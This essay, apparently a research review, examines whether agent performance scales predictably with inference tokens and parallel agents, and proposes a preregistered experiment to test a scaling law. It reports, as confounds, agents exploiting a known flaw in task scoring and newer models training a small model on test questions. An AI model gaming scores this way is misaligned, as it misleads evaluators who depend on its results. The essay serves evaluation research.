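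Running ten times as many separate agents raised the best score on all 12 tasks, by between 4% and 58%. Twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 agents did.

Wang and colleagues explain the slowdown with a short formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent samples is

μ + σ·a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Going from ten samples to 100 therefore adds about one standard deviation, and another 100 samples add only a quarter of one. A higher mean adds its full amount at every budget.

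On the graph task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For the best of 100 agents, the formula gives 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7, and the measured value was 81.5. For the best of ten teams, it gives 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1, and the measured value was 95.1. The formula was much less accurate on the attention code, where scores bunched up under a ceiling. It predicted that teams would be 1% better, and they were 40% better.

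At 100 agents, teams beat separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, by an average of 27%. The average gain falls to 12% without the Lean task, where teams scored almost three times as high as separate agents. When the researchers switched to a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, separate agents beat teams on the Lean task by about a point. Teams seem to help most with work that is hard for the model, so their advantage on any given task may not last long.

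On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried enlarging the team, average scores fell when it grew from 64 agents to 100, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. This seems at odds with OpenAI's success with a group of 10,000 agents. But Wang and colleagues ran only a few large teams, with a small model and a simple forum, while OpenAI's staff steered their groups and passed ideas between them.

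Working for longer helped very little. On the graph task, agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. When two agents worked separately for six hours each, the same total time, the better of the two averaged 57.6.

Even here, automatic checking costs money. On the chip-code tasks, each agent had its own Nvidia H100 chip for the whole run to measure the speed of its code. The $22 per agent covers only the chips that ran the model, which were H200s priced at $4.54 an hour each. If an H100 cost half as much, 12 hours of testing would add $27 per agent, more than the cost of running the model. In some runs on two of the tasks, agents also exploited a known flaw in the scoring, and the researchers excluded those runs.

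### Where extra tokens bought little

Health advice was the clearest example in AISI's experiments of a task that benefits little from more tokens. Training other AI models should benefit more, since a benchmark can score the result automatically. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten hours on four chips to improve a small Qwen model at one of three tests: school mathematics, programming or the AIME contest. They added a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed problems, then tracked the scores as the agent used more tokens.

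Most of the improvement came from the early tokens. In programming, the first half of the token budget added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8. In school mathematics, the first half brought about 90% of the improvement, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. On AIME, even in the best run, about 14 million additional tokens yielded one more correct answer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

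At the rate AISI reported for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $85 per 100 million tokens, 14 million tokens cost about $12. That is a small loss, but there was little sign that spending more would improve the results.

The agent mostly stuck to the training method it had started with. It followed all 22 suggestions for adjusting that method and none of the 21 for replacing it. When a person told it partway through to try a different method, it scored up to 17.44 points higher than when it continued on its own with the same remaining budget. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,338 earlier runs by several agents, which changed strategy between consecutive training runs only 2.1% of the time.

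The scores rose and fell during runs that the agent controlled, and the researchers didn't assign token budgets at random. Opus 4.6 is also well behind the current models. Lim and colleagues chose it partly because newer ones gave erratic results or trained the small model on the test questions. Automatic scores can therefore be misleading, since an agent that trains a model on the test questions can get a high score without making the model better.

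### How much cheap checking explains

*Interaction Scaling*, the small study of 15 programming tasks, offers a fairly direct test of AISI's explanation that extra compute helps where agents can check their work. When the researchers used the real tests to pick a correct program from many independent attempts, the model solved 13 of the 15 tasks (86.7%) within 20,000 tokens each. When the model instead saw which test had failed and revised its program, it solved all 15, a difference of two tasks.

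This suggests that a check can both find a good answer among many and identify what the model should fix. A second experiment varied the information the model got after one attempt. When the model reread its own code, with or without a tool that looks for suspicious code, it ended up solving 13 of the 15 tasks. When it saw the results of real tests, it ended up solving 14 and used about 2,600 tokens per task instead of 7,100. The one-task difference is weak evidence that test results help the model solve more tasks, but the saving in tokens is large.

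A poor check can make the output worse. In the same study, a model judging screenshots of scientific figures rated 14 of 15 as perfect, while a program that measured the positions of text and boxes found only three without faults. Slides that the model revised with the screenshot judge as reviewer ended up with more layout faults than before, while those revised with the measuring program had 73% fewer. The program also scored the final slides, so some of that improvement was guaranteed.

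These results support AISI's explanation at small budgets, but they don't show whether a model keeps improving for millions of tokens. The larger experiments suggest that good checking isn't enough for that. All 12 tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues had automatic scoring, yet the gain from using ten times as many agents ranged from 4% to 58%. More agents helped little with placing adverts because ten agents already came close to the best score anyone found. In the experiments by Lim and colleagues, the agent could accurately measure its failure on AIME but still didn't change its method.

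A task therefore needs room for improvement, a model with a reasonable chance of finding an improvement, and an easy way to check the results. A reliable check mostly reduces the harm from failed attempts, so a low success rate is acceptable, but it doesn't help if the model never succeeds.

### Reuse, delay and the price of tokens

The value of a successful result depends heavily on how often people use it. Suppose 100 agents make a piece of chip code 40% faster, at a cost of about $4,900 including the test chips. A company that spends $10 million a year on computing, 1% of it on that code, would save almost $29,000 a year. With the same 1% share, a company that spends $100,000 a year would save less than $300, too little to justify the work. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't justify that kind of spending either, because one person uses the answer once.

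Long runs also need a user who can wait. At 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes as the slowest speed users will accept, a million output tokens take almost eight hours and ten million take more than three days. Someone repairing a broken website can't wait that long for a single run. Independent attempts can run at the same time, but a large team needs a lot of hardware at once, while small teams can take turns on fewer chips. For one team of 100 agents on the attention code, Wang and colleagues needed 40 H200s to run the model and 100 H100s to test its work, all for 12 hours.

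Someone who can wait even longer may do better to postpone the whole job. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If the price falls tenfold, a task that costs $1,000 per success today would cost $100 next year, so it is worth doing now only if a year's delay would cost more than $900. Waiting made no sense for Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI believed that others were close to a solution or already had one. Willison suggested that a rumour of an unpublished proof might now be enough to make people spend millions of dollars trying to publish first.

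Prices for the strongest models may not fall so quickly, because chips are limited. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. Both figures are rough, especially the demand figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later put the growth in capacity for agents at 4.6-fold over a year, which would still leave demand growing about twice as fast.

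Agents are particularly expensive to serve. Epoch AI calculated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 input tokens. With 128,000 input tokens, as in a long agent run, they could produce 500 million per second, a fortieth as many.

The Navier–Stokes effort averaged about 410,000 output tokens per second, or less than 0.1% of that lower figure. About 1,200 such projects at once would use all of the estimated capacity, though the number could be lower because OpenAI's model was probably larger than Kimi K2.6 and would need more chips per token. Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of tokens from the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which are improving fast. Jobs that a smaller model can do would then keep getting cheaper, while jobs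 that need the best model would have to be valuable enough to justify outbidding other users for the chips.

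## What evidence would establish a law

A buyer deciding whether to pay for scarce chips to run an agent for a billion tokens needs a tested forecast of how much better the result will be than with ten million. The table compares the evidence so far on the six tests taken from training laws.

| Evidence | Fixed quantity | Formula | Thousandfold range | Forecasts beyond the fit | Replication | Known limits |
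|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and loss | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, some registered | Partly | Partly |
| Repeated attempts and coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | On existing data | Partly | Partly |
| o1 and o3 charts | Partly | No | No | No | Slope only | No |
| Longer reasoning in one attempt | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Search in Hex | Yes | Partly | No, 512-fold | On existing data | Partly | Yes |
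| Training combined with repeated attempts | Yes | Yes | For training only | For new models | No | No |
| Loops in small models | Yes | Yes | No | For new models | No | Yes |
| Agents' token budgets | Yes | No | No | No | Direction only | Partly |
| Tokens against human time | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Nobody has registered a forecast for a larger inference budget and then checked it, which is the clearest difference from training compute. Apart from that, the results on coverage, Hex and looped models come closest to a law, because each run took little compute and the experimenters could collect enough results to fit a formula. But the coverage results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, Hex is a board game, and the looped models have at most 1.3 billion parameters. Experiments on recent agents cover work that people pay for, but they have produced slopes and plateaus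 rather than tested formulas.

A second group has studied looped models. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) varied the number of loops used in training from one to eight and fitted a Chinchilla-type formula in which looping a block r times is worth r^0.46 separate blocks, so four loops are worth about 1.9 blocks. This supports the idea that loops affect loss predictably, but the paper did not test loops added after training, whose effect Prairie and colleagues described with an exponential.

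### Four curves through the same two points

Suppose an agent solves 20% of a set of tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens per task, and 40% with 10 million. Four formulas fit both scores exactly.

| Score (%) by tokens per task | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Power law in −log(success) | 6 | 20 | 40 | 59 | 74 | 84 |
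| S-curve | 9 | 20 | 40 | 64 | 83 | 93 |
| Ceiling of 50% | impossible | 20 | 40 | 47 | 49 | 50 |

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 20 percentage points on the log-linear curve, multiplies −log(success) by 0.57 on the power law, and multiplies the odds of success by 2.67 on the S-curve. On the curve that levels off at a ceiling, it reduces the remaining distance to the ceiling by two-thirds. "Power law" can also mean that the share of failures, rather than −log(success), follows a power law, in which case the forecasts for 100 million and 1 billion tokens are 55% and 66%.

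At 100 million tokens, three of the four curves in the table predict scores between 59% and 64%. AISI's cyber suite has 71 tasks. With one run on each, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 6 points, so a measured score of 61% would fit all three curves. An extra measurement at 3 million tokens would hardly help distinguish the curves, because all four predict between 29% and 32% there.

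A better test is whether successive tenfold increases in tokens bring equal gains. They do on the log-linear curve, but on the S-curve, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds 24 points, four more than the previous tenfold increase. Assuming that a task solved at one budget stays solved at the next, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 7.5 points with 71 tasks. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 1,000 tasks.

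Looking for differences between the curves at small budgets takes less compute. At 100,000 tokens, the log-linear curve predicts no successes in 71 tasks and the S-curve predicts six. But an agent might fail at that budget because it used all its tokens reading the files, and a supporter of the log-linear curve could argue that it applies only from a million tokens upward. The claim therefore has to specify the range of budgets it covers before it is tested.

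### A decisive experiment

The experimenters would keep the model, scaffold, tasks and verifier fixed, and vary only the token budget. They should use a model with public weights, because a developer can change or withdraw a commercial model before anyone repeats the experiment. The budget would rise from 100,000 to a billion tokens in tenfold steps.

Researchers would fit several formulas to the results at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens. Before starting the larger runs, they would publish the formulas, the fitted constants, the forecasts for 100 million and a billion tokens, and the error margin they will accept. In the example, an error margin of 3 points at a billion tokens would distinguish the log-linear curve from the power law but not from the S-curve.

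With 1,000 tasks and one run at each budget, the agents would use at most 1.1 trillion tokens. That would cost about $940,000 at $85 per 100 million tokens, the earlier figure for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or about $13,000 at $1.19 per 100 million, the figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Finding enough suitable tasks may be harder than funding the runs. Many would have to be tasks that an agent can solve only with hundreds of millions of tokens, and the suites described so far have a few hundred tasks at most.

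The experimenters also have to assign the budgets instead of recording how much compute each agent chose to use. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that, for a fixed agent and model, runs that used more of their computing budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. The paper cautions that this doesn't show that forcing a run to use more would improve its score, because an agent may continue when its search is already going well.

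Choosing the small runs carefully could reduce the compute needed to fit a law. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) selects experiments by how much they should improve predictions in a high-compute range excluded from the fit. On a law for training settings, the method got close to the best achievable prediction with about 1% of the usual compute. Nobody has shown that it works as well for agents, whose results vary more between identical runs.

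If the forecasts succeed, the same group should repeat the test on new tasks of the same kind, and another group should repeat it with a different model and its own scaffold. Both groups should say beforehand whether they expect the same constants or only the same formula. Testing two models on the same tasks would also show whether the newer one has a steeper curve or a higher plateau, the signs of progress Ord values most.

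### Runs that end without a success

An unsuccessful run ends when the agent gives up or reaches the token limit. Suppose 100 runs have a limit of 10 million tokens, and 40 succeed, 30 give up, and 30 are still working when they reach the limit. A higher limit can help only the last 30, so the score can't rise above 70% unless the agent behaves differently when it has more tokens. The log-linear forecast of 60% at 100 million tokens would come true only if 20 of those 30 succeeded.

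A fitted formula can use all of this information. Let F(t) be the chance that a run has succeeded by the time it has used t tokens, and G(t) the chance that it has given up. A success after t tokens enters the likelihood as the density of F at t, and a run that gives up enters as the density of G. A run that the experimenters cut off at a limit C enters as

1 − F(C) − G(C)

which is the chance that neither has happened yet. Counting the cut-off runs as permanent failures would make the curve flatten too early, while ignoring the runs that gave up would hide a ceiling.

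AISI already accounts for runs that were cut off when it estimates time horizons, but no statistical method can recover much if every run stops too early. None of the models AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A forecaster with only 10-million-token runs would have seen no completed attacks and had to work from the number of steps reached.

### Worse answers and different tasks

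The main score should measure the answer the agent would submit at each budget. The best answer so far can be a second score, but it can't show a decline.

Accuracy sometimes falls as agent runs get longer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains, partly by telling an agent to continue whenever it tried to stop. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell beyond a point that depended on the model and the domain. Each budget used a fresh run, so an agent could also fail at a larger budget just because it took a different path. Finding where a decline begins therefore requires several runs per task.

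A law that leaves out how much information the agent is given could also be wrong about whether a larger budget helps or hurts. In one task in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents estimated redshifts and were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. With no extra information, going from a short to a long budget lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71. With a middle level of information, which the paper calls "interface", the longer budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the most detailed information, every run already matched the reference score, so the budget made no difference.

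The mix of tasks also affects the curve, even when the agent's ability on each kind stays the same. Suppose that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises the score from 40% to 70% on short tasks and from 0% to 10% on long ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the score rises from 20% to 40%. If 80% of the tasks are long, it rises from 8% to 22%, a gain of 14 points instead of 20. The experimenters should forecast short and long tasks separately, then combine the forecasts for each new mix. Otherwise, replacing easy tasks with harder ones as agents solve them would look like a change in the law.

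### Repeated attempts and human baselines

At every token budget, the experimenters should compare one long run with several shorter runs that use the same total. If an agent solves 20% of tasks with a million tokens, ten independent runs of the same length could solve from 20% to 89% at least once, depending on how difficulty varies across the tasks. So a single run of 10 million tokens that solves 40% could be much better or worse than the ten short runs. Doing several short runs on each task and fitting a distribution of difficulty to the results would show which is better.

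Long runs sometimes do better in this comparison. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested one model on competitive programming with 60,000 to 7.6 million tokens per problem. Repeatedly checking and refining one answer beat independent attempts at every token budget. Refinement stopped improving the score at about 500,000 tokens, but running several refined attempts in parallel raised it further.

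Human times and scores provide the other baseline. If the experimenters know how long each task takes a person, they can distinguish using more compute on larger tasks from using more on tasks of the same size, as Redwood Research does. Skilled people should also attempt some of the tasks under several time limits. If their scores keep improving where the agent's level off, higher scores are still possible on those tasks. One eight-hour attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost $96,000 at $120 an hour, so a human baseline for all 1,000 tasks would cost about as much as the most expensive version of the agent runs.

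### How accurate existing forecasts are

AISI says it is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets, but it has not yet published any forecast errors. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. Evaluators could then use this to decide when to stop raising the budget, provided the range would not start growing again at larger budgets.

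Another approach predicts the highest score that a reward model will give to any of N answers. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) generate far fewer than N answers and use only the highest-scoring ones. They assume that the top of the reward distribution follows a normal curve, estimate its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predict the best reward with μ + σ·a(N), the formula that Wang and colleagues used for the best of N agents. The assumption looks reasonable in their examples. They drew 5,000 rewards for each of two partial solutions to an AIME problem, and a normal curve explained over 99% of the variation in the top fifth.

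They also prove that, if the assumption holds, the forecasting error is at most a constant times

√(log N · log(1/δ) / m) + (1 − α/2)^N

with probability at least 1 − δ, once m is large enough. Here α is the share of answers in the normal part of the distribution. The second term soon becomes negligible, and the first grows slowly with N. Raising N from 1,000 to a million multiplies it by only 1.4, which twice as many initial answers would offset.

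That guarantee doesn't give a numerical error in practice, because its constant depends on the reward distribution. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues used the forecasts to decide which partial solutions to continue, and measured the rewards that this search achieved. With a budget of 500 answers, they drew 50 from each partial solution and fitted the curve to only the top five. The search needs forecasts that rank the partial solutions well, even if the forecasts themselves are inaccurate. Even a perfect forecast of the reward would leave the accuracy of the answers uncertain, because an answer with a higher reward isn't necessarily correct.

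Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) tested a related method outside the range of the data used to fit it. For each of 100 to 1,000 queries, they estimated the probability that a model would produce an unwanted response. They then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger than that. This backtest covered many different queries rather than more compute on one task, but few other inference forecasts extend so far beyond their data.

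For repeated attempts, Kazdan and colleagues show most of their forecast errors on real benchmarks as colours in heat maps, but they give figures for artificial problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. From an average of four attempts per problem, their method predicted coverage after 1,000 attempts with a typical error of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But coverage there was already about 99.9%, so guessing 100% would have been about as accurate. In a harder artificial test, half of the problems were impossible for the model. When every problem got the same number of attempts, the method could not distinguish the impossible problems from the hard ones, and its forecasts were too high.

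Roberts et al. and Prairie et al. had smaller average errors, from about 1% to 8%, but they mainly predicted results for new models rather than for larger inference budgets. For training compute, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted task accuracy at up to 6.7 times the compute used in the fit. Two different formulas had average errors below 3 points. Accuracy can therefore be predictable over a short extrapolation, but a successful forecast may not reveal which formula is right.

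The programming results above show how such forecasts can fail. The model scored about 34% with 60,000 tokens and 49% with 160,000. A log-linear curve or an S-curve through those scores predicts 66% at 500,000 tokens, and a power law in −log(success) predicts 64%. The actual score was about 55%, and further refinement added nothing. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first score came from a single answer and the later ones from rounds of refinement. But all three formulas missed by around 10 points at only about three times the largest budget used to fit them.

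### Results that would count against a law

A score outside the published margin counts against the formula for that model and that kind of task. If the agent in the example scored 47% at 100 million tokens, with enough tasks to rule out chance, the log-linear curve, the power law and the S-curve would all be wrong. Their supporters could add a ceiling afterwards, but they would need to make a new forecast and test it.

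Any formula for token budgets should also predict better than the assumption that the score will stay the same. One that does worse is useless as a forecast, however well it fits past data. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* compares forecasts of agents' best scores on research tasks with this assumption. It reports separately on runs whose best score never rises after the forecast, because assuming no change is exactly right for them.

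Other results would undermine the explanation for the curve without changing the curve itself. If one long run did no better than the same number of tokens split among short runs, the spread of difficulty across tasks would be enough to explain the gain. If removing leaked answers eliminated the gain, the curve would have measured cheating. The case for a law covering a whole field of work would also be weaker if each new set of tasks needed new constants that nobody could predict.

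A plateau would not count against a law if the formula had predicted its height from the smaller runs.

### Whether a local rule is enough

Many people who need forecasts don't need a general law. An evaluator may only want to know how one model would do on one set of tasks with ten times the budget. Zhao argues that the word "law" needs care, since a fitted exponent describes "the marginal return of one resource in a specified regime". A local rule can be useful without universal constants. For example, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* predicts the best way to coordinate agents from measurable properties of the task, and its predictions were right for 87% of the configurations held out of the fit. They were not tested at larger budgets, but they would already help someone choose a design.

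The only requirement an evaluator can drop for a local rule is that the same formula work for other models and tasks. The rule still has to predict performance at compute budgets outside the range used to fit it, because the evaluator's main uncertainty is where the model's performance will level off, and a good fit at small budgets doesn't settle that.

Forecasters of future AI need more evidence, because they have to predict the performance of models that nobody can test yet. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that by January 2026 models would score 54% on SWE-Bench with a basic scaffold and up to 87% with an optimised one. It called these forecasts conservative because they left out possible gains from more test-time compute. To include those gains, a forecaster would need to know how the curve relating performance to test-time compute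 changes from one model to the next.

The evidence on whether a scaling rule holds across model releases is discouraging. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in the gain per token across release periods. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a rule fitted to individual tasks may not hold for the next release. A local rule is enough for deciding whether to pay for a larger run today, but not for forecasting next year's models or for giving a regulator one exchange rate between training and inference compute.
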